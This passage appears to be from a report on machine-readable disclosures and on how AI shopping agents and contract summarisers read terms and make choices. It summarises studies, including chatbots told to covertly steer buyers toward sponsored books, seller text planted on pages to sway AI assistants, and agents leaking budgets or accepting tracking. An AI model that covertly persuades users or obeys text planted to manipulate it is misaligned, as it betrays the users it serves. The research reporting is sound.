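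In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) measured how common errors were in compact policies. They collected the policies of 33,139 websites and wrote software to find codes that did not exist, required codes that were missing, and codes that contradicted each other, such as a site declaring telemarketing but no collection of phone numbers. They found errors at 11,176 sites, or 34%. Internet Explorer's default setting would have flagged only 263 of the faulty policies.

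Some errors were plainly accidents, such as swapped letters. A few web hosts also repeated one bad policy across many sites, and tripod.com alone accounted for 23% of the errors. The error rate falls to 24% when counted by domain. But thousands of sites had copied their codes from the same few places. One invalid string appeared 2,756 times, and Leon and colleagues traced it to Microsoft's support website, which recommended it as a workaround for developers whose cookies Internet Explorer was blocking.

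Another string, from a blog post on how to make a cookie survive any privacy setting, appeared 4,360 times. All its codes were valid, so it is not counted among the 11,176 errors. The researchers checked 30 of the sites that used it by hand. They found no privacy policy on half of them, and on the other half the policy did not properly match the codes. The 34% is therefore a minimum for the share of sites with faulty statements, because software can reject a malformed statement but cannot tell from the codes alone whether a valid one is true.

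Honest companies also had a reason to dislike the compact policy. It lumped all of a site's data and purposes together, so a site that shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details private had to declare that it collected and shared both. A truthful policy could therefore make a company look worse than it was and lead the browser to block its cookies, even though the browser accepted cookies from sites with meaningless codes. Facebook eventually replaced its codes with an English sentence saying that it had no P3P policy, and the browser accepted that too.

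Almost nobody was checking P3P policies. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, had given its seal to 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies had errors, the same rate as at other sites. TRUSTe told the researchers that it did not routinely review P3P. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on. The US Federal Trade Commission seemed to have the power to punish false ones, but by June 2012 it had taken no public action over P3P.

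Cranor thinks the largest barrier to adopting P3P was the lack of any incentive, ahead of the standard's technical faults. Government pressure had eased by the time the standard came out in 2002, and industry had largely lost interest. Firefox, Safari and Chrome never implemented it. The W3C closed the working group in 2006 because too few companies were taking part.

The data could be useful when accurate. Cranor's team built a shopping search engine that turned P3P policies into a simple privacy rating next to each result, and asked 89 people to buy two items with their own credit cards. The researchers arranged the prices so that the shops with the best policies charged the most. Without ratings, most people bought from the cheapest shops. With them, a significant number paid extra for privacy, especially when the rating appeared in the search results, before they had visited a shop. So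 P3P failed because hardly anyone supplied true data or enforced accuracy, not because consumers were indifferent.

The AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025) compares disclosures to the messages that computers exchange to find each other, and suggests starting with a small standard and letting it grow. Starting small is good advice, but senders mostly have their own reasons to keep those messages accurate, since a website that publishes the wrong network address gets no visitors. Privacy codes lacked this safeguard, because a website could get what it wanted by publishing the wrong one.

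### A signal that companies must obey

Another line of work had the browser tell the site what the user wanted, instead of having the site describe itself. Do Not Track, proposed in 2009, was a single line that a browser added to each request, and every major browser adopted it. No law required websites to respond. Cranor reported in 2012 that few did, and the standards group was still arguing over what "tracking" meant.

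Global Privacy Control (GPC) works in nearly the same way, but the law behind it is different. The browser sends the value 1, meaning "do not sell or share my personal information". California's 2018 privacy law gave residents the right to opt out of the sale of their data and to appoint someone to opt out for them. According to the W3C, the state's attorney general told businesses in January 2021 that the signal counts as a legally binding opt-out. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, dates the signal's real force to 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora settled a case brought partly over its failure to honour GPC. Colorado followed in 2024, and Connecticut, Montana, Oregon and Texas now recognise such signals too.

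GPC gives consumers no information, so it is not a disclosure, but it is useful here because it isolates the effect of the duty to respond. Software can easily send and read both signals, so the format cannot explain why one has had more effect.

Even so, compliance is poor. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, visited 11,708 sites with software that sent the signal. About a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share personal data used at least one of four standard ways to record a visitor's choice. Of those, 44% recorded the opt-out everywhere they should have in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024. In 2026 the audit firm webXray alleged that Google ignored the signal 86% of the time, according to The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*. That figure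 is not directly comparable with the others because the audit examined network traffic to an advertising company.

An opt-out can also be lost after a website receives it. The website has to pass the signal to the advertisers on its pages, and the industry has a common format for doing so. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) followed opt-outs through that format and found that some never reached advertisers, and that advertisers did not always respect those that did.

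These numbers are poor for a legal duty, but regulators can act on them. An outsider can turn the signal on, load a page and check whether the data still flows. A P3P policy, by contrast, described what a company did with data on its own servers, where outsiders could not check it. One privacy consultant told Bloomberg Government that enforcement has increased partly because checking is now easy (*California Pushes Companies to Bolster Data Sharing Opt Outs*). California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint sweep in September 2025. Sephora paid $1.2 million, and Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026, a record for California but a small sum for Disney.

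California is still tightening the rules. From 2027, every browser must offer the signal. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026), the state's privacy agency, proposed regulations that would name GPC and require businesses to honour it before they start any tracking used to sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

A browser can attach the signal to every request from one place, but AI agents may pass a user's data along a chain. An agent booking a trip may give the traveller's name and dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them to a hotel's agent, and the traveller knows only about the first agent. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes building preferences into the protocols that agents use to communicate with tools and each other, and presents eight working prototypes. It also concludes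 from P3P and Do Not Track that the technical design and the legal duty have to develop together. If the law does not bind the hotel, the hotel can ignore the traveller's preference even when it arrives intact.

### Company accounts and the people who write them

Unlike P3P, financial reporting has readers with money at stake and a regulator that punishes false statements. Starting in 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) phased in XBRL, a system of standard labels for the figures in company accounts. When companies tag their net income, software can extract the figure from thousands of reports without working out each one's layout.

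The XBRL mandate was meant partly to help small investors, who cannot afford teams of analysts. Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014), in *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate*, found signs of the opposite in the early period. After companies adopted the tags, the gap between the buying and selling price of their shares widened around the release of annual reports. Dealers usually widen that gap when they fear trading against someone better informed, so investors who already had good software probably gained first. That may have changed as tools became cheaper. Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that companies put more figures in their footnotes once they had to tag the footnotes in detail.

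Companies also adjust their wording for machines. Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang studied this by counting how often software, rather than people, downloaded each company's annual and quarterly reports from the SEC. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), NBER's summary of the working paper. The researchers used a company's past downloads to estimate how many machine readers it could expect.

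They then looked at whether companies with more machine readers wrote differently. Some of the changes were harmless. Companies whose expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher had filings that were 0.24 standard deviations easier for software to process, for example because they marked their tables properly.

The test of wording relied on a change in how software measured tone. For decades, people had measured tone with a general-purpose list of negative words from Harvard. In 2011 two finance scholars, Loughran and McDonald, published a list made for company reports, and investors' software soon used it widely. Companies that expected many machine readers then cut the words on the new list, which software now counted against them, relative to similar words that appeared only on the old one. If companies were simply becoming more cheerful, negative words from both lists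 should have declined together.

The effect is small. A one-standard-deviation increase in machine readership was associated with a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share of negative words, or ten fewer in a text of 10,000 words. But the effect also appeared on calls with investors, where voice-analysis software of the kind investors might use rated managers as sounding more positive and excited if their companies had more machine readers.

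The study does not show that these companies hid losses, since a manager can drop the word "loss" from a sentence while the accounts still show it. Companies were not randomly assigned their machine readers, but the comparison between the word lists rules out many other explanations. The published version, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), adds a second turning point, the arrival in 2018 of BERT, a language model that interprets words in context. Measured negativity again fell more where machine readership was higher. This is evidence that companies keep adapting their wording when the software reading it improves.

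### Hospital prices

The largest recent American experiment in machine-readable disclosure is a federal rule that has required each hospital, since January 2021, to publish a file of its charges. The file includes the rates the hospital has negotiated with each insurer, which had mostly been secret. Hospitals must also display prices for 300 services that patients can schedule in advance. Patients were unlikely to open the file, which can run to millions of rows. It was intended for employers, insurers, researchers and companies that build comparison tools.

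Most hospitals did not comply with the rule at first. Haque, Ahmadzada and colleagues (2022), in *Adherence to a Federal Hospital Price Transparency Law*, checked 5,239 hospitals six to nine months after it took effect. Only 1,029, about 20%, had posted an adequate file, and 300 had met both requirements. The maximum penalty was then $300 a day, or about $110,000 a year, a small sum for a hospital that wants to keep its rates from rivals and insurers. The government raised the maximum for the largest hospitals to about $2 million a year, starting in 2022.

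More files followed, but their quality was uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in October 2024 that inconsistent formats and missing or wrong prices had kept insurers, employers and others from using the data on a large scale. It also found that the agency in charge did not know whether the files were accurate and complete. A standard template became compulsory only in July 2024, three and a half years after the rule began. Data companies such as Turquoise Health gather the files and sell access to a cleaned-up version, but the users are mostly the industry's own negotiators.

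The better-measured effects on prices come from earlier state websites. Brown (2019), in *Equilibrium Effects of Health Care Price Information*, studied a New Hampshire site that showed insured patients what a medical scan would cost them at each provider. The site cut the cost of scans by about 5% for patients and 4% for insurers. Christensen, Floyd and Maffett (2020), in *The Only Prescription Is Transparency*, studied state websites that listed hospitals' official charges, which few insured patients actually pay. They found that the listed charges fell by about 5% but the amounts that patients and insurers paid did not.

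Publishing prices can also raise them if sellers read the data more closely than buyers do. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to strengthen competition. Average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, most likely because each firm could see and match its rivals' discounts. Similarly, a hospital that learns an insurer pays a neighbouring hospital more can use that to argue for higher rates.

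### Privacy labels in the app store

Apple introduced a system similar to P3P in December 2020. Developers who submit an app must pick from a fixed menu to say what data it collects and why, and Apple shows the answers in its store as a label with pictures. Apple controls the store and could refuse any app with a false label, which gives it more power over apps than any browser maker had over websites.

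*Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (Koch, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Apple's privacy labels were true. The researchers put known data on a phone, opened 1,687 apps from the German store one at a time without touching the screen, and recorded what each app sent over the network. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that their labels did not declare. The real share was probably higher, because an app that nobody logs into or uses has little to send. The researchers concluded that Apple had not validated the labels when it approved the apps. A powerful gatekeeper can make labels accurate, but only if it runs tests like this one.

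### What language models change

P3P's designers spent years on its vocabulary. Cranor counted about three dozen proposed types of data recipient before the group settled on six, and her later tools used only three. Critics called the result both too complicated and too crude. A language model makes most of this work unnecessary. It can read the ordinary policy and answer the user's own question, such as whether the company shares location data with insurers, without a committee having to foresee it. It also works without companies adopting a standard, as long as they publish something. For hospital files, a model can write the code to reconcile a hundred layouts, but it cannot fill in a price that the hospital left out.

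Fixed formats still make it easier to hold companies to account. A company that ticks "not shared" and then shares data has told a lie that a regulator can prove. If it instead writes that it "may work with partners to improve your experience", even a perfect reader learns almost nothing, and a court will have trouble calling the sentence false. A blank field is also easier to spot than a topic missing from a long document. The compulsory fields that Busch proposes are therefore still worth having, though software could read them from a plain web page.

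Language models also make some kinds of checking much faster. Leon and colleagues compared codes with written policies at only a few dozen sites, because reading the policies took people too long. A model could do this for all 33,139 sites and list every contradiction. A regulator could also have agents open thousands of apps, use them as a customer would and log what they send. These checks would catch companies that contradict themselves or whose conduct is visible from outside, but not a company that lies consistently about what happens on its own servers.

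Companies still have an incentive to tailor their disclosures to the machines that read them. How far they can mislead a model this way depends on how well models read, which researchers can test. In the meantime, the Internet Explorer case suggests a precaution. The browser accepted meaningless answers, so companies learned to send them. An AI agent that refused to buy when a seller's terms were missing or unintelligible would encourage sellers to write clear ones, if enough buyers used such an agent and kept using it when it turned down a bargain.

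## How accurately an AI reads and whether it acts on what it reads

To refuse a seller's bad terms, an AI agent has to find them, understand them and give them enough weight to pass up a low price. The earlier calculation of how AI readers could drive out a bad clause assumed that they detect it 80% of the time. Studies of models reading real contracts and privacy policies give some idea of whether that is realistic, and simulated shops show how agents use the information they are given. On the whole, the models are better at understanding information than at using it to make choices.

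### The first contract summaries

Arbel and Becher asked several language models to shorten and simplify the consumer contracts of companies such as Netflix and Google without losing information. They used standard formulas to measure length and readability, and their own judgment to assess the quality of the summaries. Their chapter came out in 2025, but the models, which included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, date from about 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

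Simplifying the contracts cut the average reading time from almost 21 minutes to about six. The gain in simplicity varied much more. The best model brought the text down to roughly the reading level of a ten- or eleven-year-old, but the average improvement was only about one and a half school grades, and some models made the contracts harder to read. Other tests of older models also had uneven results. In an example from *APPSI-139* (2026), GPT-4o summarized part of a privacy policy by repeating almost all of it.

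To check what the summaries left out, Arbel and Becher listed 11 "traps" for customers in Spotify's terms. ChatGPT and Claude each mentioned most of them but missed different ones, so a customer would have learned more from using both than from using either alone.

The researchers then had GPT-4 simplify individual clauses, and some of its mistakes concerned customers' rights:

- The *Wall Street Journal*'s arbitration clause lets customers take complaints to state and federal agencies. The simplified version omitted this.
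- Netflix's terms make payments non-refundable only as far as the law permits. The simplified version said that Netflix could not give refunds.
- Amazon's terms pass the risk of loss to the buyer once the carrier has the parcel. The simplified version said who owned the goods by then, but did not make clear who would bear the loss if they never arrived.

Arbel and Becher conclude that these tools cannot replace a lawyer but are much better than not reading at all. That is probably right on average, but trusting the summary might keep a Netflix customer from asking for a refund that she might have requested if she had read nothing.

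### Newer models on privacy policies

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest public models in January 2026. Most tasks used the privacy policies of ten popular free apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and Temu, totaling about 52,600 words. Each model received either a simple request like one an ordinary user might type or a detailed one that defined the terms.

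Precision is the share of the model's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two into one number.

| Task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a policy contains the disclosures that Article 13 of EU data protection law requires | F1 of 85% to 94% | Few mistakes of either kind |
| Label passages on the company's own data collection | Precision 81.8%, recall 70.9% | Misses about three in ten |
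| Label passages on sharing data with others | Precision 91.4%, recall 70.8% | Misses about three in ten |
| Find statements that contradict each other | Precision 9% to 26% | Most warnings are false |

The labelling tests compared the models with expert annotations of ten older policies. Some of the models' "misses" are probably defensible readings, since experts also disagree with one another, and Aryal and colleagues consider the models' scores comparable to the agreement among human annotators. Human readers also make plain mistakes. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compared its researchers' answers about privacy policies with a model's and traced four of the disagreements to the researchers' own errors, some of which came from overlooking a statement in a long document.

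The contradiction test went much worse. The two models, each run with two prompts, produced about 120 warnings, of which 18 were genuine. One false alarm flagged WhatsApp's policy for naming an Irish company as the provider for European users and a US company as the contact for privacy questions. Fifteen of the 18 real contradictions turned up in only one of the four combinations of model and prompt, and no single combination came close to finding them all. The models still did better than the specialised software researchers had built for the job, which found none.

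The results suggest that a model is fairly reliable when a user asks whether a policy contains a particular thing, and much less reliable when she asks whether anything in it is wrong. An ordinary customer is more likely to ask the second question. Giving GPT-5.2 definitions raised its precision on contradictions from 9% to 26%, but she is unlikely to supply them. Contradictions are unusually hard to find, and developers have since released stronger models, so false alarms may be less of a problem with plainly harmful clauses.

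Applying a rule is harder than finding it, especially when its exceptions have their own exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on such rules, including who qualifies for a benefit and which claims an insurance policy covers. In the March 2026 baseline tests, no model approved an ineligible applicant or a claim that the policy did not cover. That is reassuring for someone choosing insurance, who would suffer most from believing she had cover that she lacked. Someone who has already had an accident would suffer more from being told that a valid claim was not covered.

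The same tests showed that accuracy can change without notice. Several results did not hold up six weeks later with the same prompt and test software, and a model can change while its name stays the same. A regulator who certifies an AI reader might therefore be responsible for a noticeably different one two months later.

### Questions the documents don't answer

Even an accurate reader can do little with a document that contradicts itself. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) used language models to look for privacy policies that make a promise and elsewhere describe a practice that undercuts it. A typical one says the company does not sell personal information, then later describes passing customers' details to advertising partners. A panel of three models confirmed at least one such conflict at 15 of 123 companies, or 12.2%.

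Brackin treats this as a minimum because the method filtered out many pairs of statements before the panel saw them, and the rate rose to 20.3% in a rerun without one of the filters. But no human expert checked the panel's verdicts, and Aryal and colleagues' results give reason to suspect that some are false alarms. A majority vote of three models should remove some of these, though nobody knows how many. When two statements do conflict, an AI reader can show the user both but cannot tell her which one describes what the company does.

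Other documents leave out what the buyer needs. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot test of merchants' websites from the point of view of a shopping agent. They wrote concrete buying instructions with conditions on, for example, the total cost, return terms and exact version of the product, then checked whether each merchant's published information was enough to tell if each condition was met.

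They could not confirm that any purchase would meet the agent's instructions. Every merchant left either a total or a refund term undetermined, although one had published enough to show that the agent should reject the purchase. An agent that refused to buy whenever the terms were incomplete would have bought nothing. This strengthens Busch's case for compulsory fields.

### Choosing badly from complete information

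Even when sellers disclose everything, an AI buyer may not choose well. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) built a simulated subscription market with two sellers. Each seller set a monthly markup and chose one of three ways to describe its fees, ranging from direct rules to a version that required unit conversions. No description hid or misstated a fee. A language model then saw both contracts and how much each service was worth to the customer, and chose one contract or neither.

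With a calculator, the model picked the best offer 84.00% of the time. In another condition, it received the verified total price of each contract and had little left to do but subtract the price from the value, yet it picked the best offer only 68.57% of the time. So even with verified prices, it chose wrongly in nearly a third of cases.

Customers can still be worse off with the calculator, because sellers can adjust their prices to the mistakes that buyers make. Ning calculated the pricing strategies where neither seller would gain by changing its strategy alone. Under the worst of these for customers, their benefit was 53.06 units when the AI received verified totals and 32.92 when it had the calculator. A buyer who makes few mistakes can be very profitable for sellers if those mistakes tend to happen on the most overpriced offers, which gives sellers a reason to raise prices.

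The ranking is uncertain, because when Ning repeated the calculation on resampled sets of scenarios, the advantage of disclosure ranged from about −13 to +34 units and so might be zero. The market was also artificial, and its totals were correct by design, whereas under a real rule someone would have to check them. But the study is a good reason not to judge an AI reader by its accuracy score alone. It also suggests that a duty to state the total price might still help customers whose agents can do the arithmetic.

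### What sways an agent in a shop

Real shops surround the facts with rankings, badges and sales talk. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock online shop to measure how much these affect an agent's purchases. The agent saw a page of eight products in two rows of four, based on Amazon listings for goods ranging from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers told it to buy something that would suit a typical person. They created 500 versions of the page for each category, randomly changing the products' positions, tags, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because the changes were random, differences in what the agent bought show the effect of each one.

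The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for price and position follow from the effects Allouah and colleagues estimated, assuming nothing else on the page changes.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
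| Gains an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Moves to the top row with a "Sponsored" tag | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

The "Sponsored" tag is the closest thing in this shop to a mandated disclosure, since consumer law commonly requires sellers and platforms to identify paid placement. The tag made all three agents less likely to choose a product, as lawmakers would want, and the effect was about as large as that of a 9% to 17% price rise. But advertisers also get a better position for their money, and for two of the three agents the better position helped the product far more than the tag hurt it.

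Some of the agents' mistakes were basic. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. Agents made fewer such errors when the differences were larger.

Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the web page with a plain list of product data also made little difference, so a machine-readable format does not by itself make an agent unbiased. Instructions to favor low prices made the agents more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" tag. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom one, so a seller's ranking strategy can suddenly stop working when a model is updated.

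To test how sellers could respond, Allouah and colleagues also had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. In three-quarters of the tests, this made no significant difference. In the rest, the product's share of purchases rose by between 9 and 24 percentage points, a large gain for changing a few words. Any seller can do this with a chatbot and some patience, and rivals can do the same in response.

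### Whether machines lack human biases

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents ignore the sales tactics that work on tired or hurried people. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. Each agent could look at two product pages and had to put one product in the basket. On some pages the researchers added one sentence below the product's title, such as a claim that it was a best seller or that an expert recommended it. They also asked 30 people to make 50 choices each between the same products.

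Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people. Their results support this strongly for star ratings, which raised the chance of choosing a product by 5 percentage points among people and by 81 points for o4 Mini. The support is less clear for the added sentences, which moved people by 9.9 points. In the same test, eight of the 17 models moved by more than that, with Claude Sonnet 4 the highest at 37.2 points, and the other nine moved by less. The sentences had larger effects, of up to 62 points, in tests where the two products had the same price and rating, but those tests did not include people.

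When two products are otherwise identical, an added sentence is the only basis for choosing between them, so a large effect isn't necessarily a bias. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, instead measured influence in money. They showed agents two matched products, added a sentence to one and raised its price until the agents chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials with seven models, six kinds of cue each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the price premium needed to cancel them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, agents were as likely to choose $121 headphones with the added sentence as an otherwise identical $100 pair.

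One of the strongest effects came from wording a fact differently. Agents favored a product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one whose description said that 1 in 10 buyers returns it. This matters for disclosure law because a seller could state a required fact truthfully and still influence the choice. Claims about popularity are harder to judge. A best seller may really be better, as Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent that pays more for one is not necessarily irrational. But the researchers had invented the claims, and the agents could not check them.

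Sellers can also put text on a page to influence the AI rather than the shopper. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which such text led commercial search assistants to promote one seller's products and disparage its rivals'. Each seller had a reason to add such text, but as more did, the assistants recommended all of the products less often.

Agents therefore respond to many of the same cues as people, but probably for different reasons. People rely on badges partly because comparing forty products is tiring. Since agents don't tire, Cherep and colleagues suspect that agents' habits come from their training. If so, shortening the page will not help much, but clear instructions might. When the researchers told agents that the user did not trust experts, expert recommendations had almost no effect. But the agents overreacted, and a single stated preference tended to outweigh everything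 else.

### Agents that meet a consent notice or a harmful term

European law requires websites to ask for consent before using most tracking cookies, so cookie banners are mandated notices that AI agents often encounter. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports how three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, dealt with three kinds of banner, ten times each. Every banner had an "Accept All" button, but the option to refuse appeared only after another click.

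When the cookie banner blocked the page, the agents accepted everything in 28 of 30 trials. When the banner could be ignored, GPT-4o always ignored it, but the other two models accepted everything every time. No agent ever opened the detailed settings. This looks much like the behavior of a person who wants to get to the page. However, all three models refused in every trial to accept a banner with lurid, contradictory language meant to pressure visitors. They could evidently recognise an obvious trick, but they agreed to the same kind of tracking when asked politely. The agents had not been told the user's views on privacy, and one instructed to refuse cookies might have looked for the button to do so.

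The best evidence on harmful terms comes from Cherep and colleagues, who added sentences to product pages, including "This product cannot be returned—Final sale." On average, agents chose a product significantly less often when its page carried this warning. That is encouraging, particularly because nobody had asked them to care about returns. By contrast, Marotta-Wurgler found that software shoppers who opened a license were just as likely to buy when its terms were one-sided.

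But the warning sat directly below the product's title, in seven plain words. A real seller would more likely put the term in a linked document, where an agent would have to find it, recognise it in legal language and still act on it at the checkout. The agent might not act on it, because contract clauses usually appear late in a purchase. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, gave computer-using agents harmless instructions in situations that turned out to be harmful, and found that the models' safety training mostly took effect in the first few steps and rarely afterwards.

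Users can make their agents more likely to act on the terms they read by telling them which ones to refuse. Cherep and colleagues' results suggest that an agent would follow an instruction such as "never buy anything I can't return" almost exactly. Few people could think of all the relevant terms unprompted, so developers could also ask about returns, automatic renewal and data sharing when a user first sets up an agent.

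### What people do with an AI's summary

An AI's summary of a contract is itself a new disclosure, which a person still has to read, understand and act on. Making the summary short does not ensure that she will. Even six minutes is far longer than the NameDrop students spent on the terms they accepted. Arbel and Becher concede in *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* that consumers may never use such AI tools, even free ones.

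People who do read summaries seem to get something from them. The project *Terms of Service; Didn't Read* condenses websites' legal documents into short statements and an overall grade. Soneji, Panda and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about these summaries in *Signed, Sealed,... Confused*. Most said they understood the summaries, and respondents saw a bias towards the service provider in about two-thirds of cases. But saying you understand a clause is weaker evidence of understanding than answering questions about it correctly, and people who notice an unfair term may still use the site.

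AI summaries can also change what readers think. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries that stressed either the benefits or the harms of an issue. Both kinds shifted some of the readers' attitudes or intentions, and the effects were stronger among people who trusted AI more. Among those with high trust, a summary that stressed benefits was also more persuasive at the top of the page than in the middle. The study concerned search results, but summaries of contracts probably have similar effects. A summary that begins with the free trial and ends with the renewal fee could leave a trusting customer with a more favorable view than one that gives the same facts in reverse order.

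Few people are likely to check a summary against the original, since anyone willing to spend 21 minutes reading the contract would not have needed the summary. Developers could make checking easier by linking each sentence to the clause it came from. A Netflix customer could then click on the line about refunds and see the contract's wording about what the law permits. Links would not help the *Wall Street Journal* reader whose summary omits her right to complain to an agency, because it would have no sentence about that right to click on.

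A fixed list of questions would be a better defence against omissions. For every contract, the AI would have to report on refunds, renewal, disputes and data sharing, and say when the contract doesn't mention one of them. This suits the models, which Aryal and colleagues found most accurate when checking a document against a known list of requirements. Somebody would have to decide what goes on the list, just as lawmakers have always had to decide which facts to include in disclosure rules.

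## Whom the AI reader serves

An AI agent can read every contract correctly and still recommend the seller that pays its provider. Providers have a reason to build agents like that. Models are expensive to run, and Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) that usage keeps growing faster than revenue, which makes advertising attractive. Some companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations.

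### A chatbot that sells

Salvi and colleagues measured how far such a chatbot could steer shoppers. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to browse a real catalogue of Kindle titles and choose one to receive afterwards. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others chatted with one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

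The table shows how often people in each group chose a sponsored book, and how well they could tell afterwards which books the shop had promoted. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that the shop had actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
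| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement did little, and almost all of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. The five models did not differ significantly. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any steering, so most people did not notice it. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot favored.

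The label and the warning together cut the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The margins of error are wide enough to include a true drop of about 12 points, so the label may have done some good. Even with a drop that large, nearly half of the participants would have chosen a sponsored book.

This result is worse than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, in which a statement of purpose halved a campaign chatbot's influence. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that shoppers expect a shop to promote things, whereas few people expect a chatbot to have been told to hide its aim.

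The figures also suggest that providers could easily accept a labelling rule. A chatbot that pushed sponsored books under a clear label sold more of them than one that pushed them secretly. If providers support "Sponsored" labels, lawmakers shouldn't take that as evidence that the labels protect anybody.

It is less clear whether the steering hurt anyone. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the rest. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not reliably differ. After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, so most people stood by their choice.

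But the books in the experiment were free. In a real shop, a sponsor has to recover the cost of the promotion, probably through a higher price, and a seller whose product does badly on its merits has the most to gain from paying. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect many purchases without most buyers noticing, but how much buyers lose depends on which sellers pay to redirect them.

### A faithful agent can give its user away

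An agent that takes no money from sellers may still weaken its user's position, because it has to talk to sellers to buy from them, and sellers want to know the most each customer would pay.

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a language model shop for wireless headphones by exchanging up to four rounds of messages with a seller's AI. In half of the 720 conversations, the shopping agent's instructions described the customer without stating a budget. One customer, for example, was a consultant who travelled often and wanted a reliable premium product. In the other half, the instructions gave a maximum budget and told the agent to keep it strictly confidential. The customers' maximum budgets ranged from $50 to $500. A separate model that had not seen the product catalogue read each conversation and estimated the customer's maximum budget.

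For every extra dollar in the true limit, the estimate rose by only 21 cents when the agent had a confidential number and by a full dollar when it had a description. The average error was $92 with a number and $48 with a description.

So the agents mostly kept the secret they were told to keep but revealed the one they had no instructions about. An agent shopping for an audiophile asks about audiophile features, and an agent shopping for a student treats a $40 difference as important. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence. Deleting every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations hardly helped, since the estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar. They conclude that telling agents to be discreet cannot stop the leak, because agents reveal the information by doing their job well.

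Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to suggest a particular level of spending, so their test shows how well one model infers the level they intended. A real consultant may spend less than the job suggests. The seller's AI also didn't use the estimates to set prices. But a shop that believes one customer would pay $300 for headphones it sells to others at $200 could use that information to charge the customer more.

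The remedies they suggest, such as an intermediary that hides the buyer's identity, would make the agent's service less personal. Their results point to a cruder option that users already have, which is to give the agent a budget and a list of features instead of details about their lives. The agent would then reveal less about them, but its choices would be more generic.

### Shops that shut agents out

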